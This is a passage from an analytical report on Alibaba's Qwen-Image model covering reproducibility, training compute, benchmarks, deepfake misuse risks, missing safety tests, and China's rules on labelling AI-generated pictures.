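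A data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100 can sustain roughly 400 trillion operations per second in training, so the run would take about 70,000 to 800,000 processor-hours, or three days to five weeks on 1,000 processors. The true figure is higher, because the estimate leaves out captions, reference pictures, the attention calculation, reinforcement learning and failed experiments. Captions matter most at the low end, where a 256-pixel picture would take up only 64 large tokens, fewer than a detailed caption. Even so, the estimate suggests that a well-funded company or a national research centre could get enough computing power for the run.

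The data would be harder to replace. A team could assemble a billion captioned pictures from public sources, as Microsoft's Mage team did, but it would have to guess Alibaba's mix of data. No public dataset can supply the feedback from Alibaba's users that goes into the data flywheel. The reward models also depend on human ratings, and training them on ratings from people with different tastes would change the pictures the image model produces.

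For these reasons, an outside team could build a similar model but couldn't reproduce this one closely enough to check its results. If their model turned out worse, the cause could be a flaw in Alibaba's method or a difference in the data, and the report wouldn't help them tell which.

The text reconstruction benchmark, OmniDoc-TokenBench, is easier to reuse. Outsiders can rebuild it from public documents by following Zhang and colleagues' cropping rules, then test any autoencoder whose weights they have, including the one in 2.1. Other developers have also adopted Qwen-Image-Bench, for example to evaluate Swift-Image. Both benchmarks make future models easier to compare, with or without access to 2.0's weights.

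### Realistic people and the risk of misuse

Zhao and colleagues mention one safety measure, a filter that removes "inappropriate content" from the captioned pictures at the start of pre-training. They don't give its threshold or error rate. They list no filters for the editing examples added in the next stage, though they apply stricter versions of the earlier filters to the fine-tuning data.

Filtering sexual images out of the training data makes a model worse at producing them. It doesn't prevent a realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs, which a model can learn to make from harmless photographs. Filtering is also only partly effective when the weights are published, because anyone can train a small add-on with the missing kind of picture, just as wuli.art trained one to make the first Qwen-Image faster.

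The rest of the training makes deceptive pictures easier to produce, because it rewards realistic portraits and unchanged faces and preserves the model's knowledge of what celebrities look like. These abilities are useful for a family portrait or an advertisement with a paid actor, but they can also be used to show a real person at an event that never happened.

Two of the report's examples show how close legitimate uses are to deceptive ones. One takes a picture of a person and places them in a sunny Swiss landscape, where a painter is making their portrait. The team praises the result for preserving the face, sunglasses and cardigan pattern. The other asks for a photorealistic phone screenshot from a TikTok-style video app, showing a young man on the subway, and specifies the clock, battery level, user name and number of likes. The team uses it to compare portraits, but a model that can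 do this well can also fabricate a social media post.

The report describes no safety tests. It doesn't say how often the model produces sexual images, forged documents or recognisable images of private individuals when asked, or whether the Prompt Enhancer refuses or softens harmful prompts. When OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o in 2025, it published figures on how often its safeguards stopped harmful requests and how often they blocked harmless ones. Alibaba may run similar tests internally, but outsiders can't check the results.

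### Watermarks, blocked requests and China's labelling rules

A service can also check requests and pictures. In 2025, Alibaba Cloud's interface for the first Qwen-Image returned an error when content failed its check. It could also add a visible "Qwen-Image" watermark in the bottom right corner, but this was off by default. If the 2.0 service has kept that default, developers receive pictures without a visible mark unless they ask for one.

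Chinese law requires more than an optional watermark. Under the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, providers of AI services to the public have to label pictures in two ways:

- An explicit label is one that people can see. The accompanying national standard requires wording that identifies the picture as AI-generated, in characters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side. On a picture of 2048 by 2048 pixels, that is about 102 pixels.
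- An implicit label is information in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

A watermark reading only "Qwen-Image" would probably not meet the first requirement, since it contains no reference to AI or to the picture being generated. However, the rules let a provider omit the visible label at a user's request if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. A company that builds its own app on Alibaba's interface can also have labelling duties towards its customers. An unmarked picture from the interface therefore doesn't prove a violation.

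China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, also require a service that edits faces to remind its users to inform the person in the picture and get that person's separate consent. Doing so is largely left to the users, because the service receives only an uploaded photograph.

Labels are also easy to lose. A screenshot discards the metadata, and cropping can remove a visible mark in a corner. The rules prohibit removing labels maliciously and require online platforms to check uploaded files for metadata, but a file without metadata is hard to identify as AI-generated. Someone who downloads the Qwen-Image-2.1 weights and runs the model on their own computer bypasses the service's checks, and can remove any label or content filter from the software.
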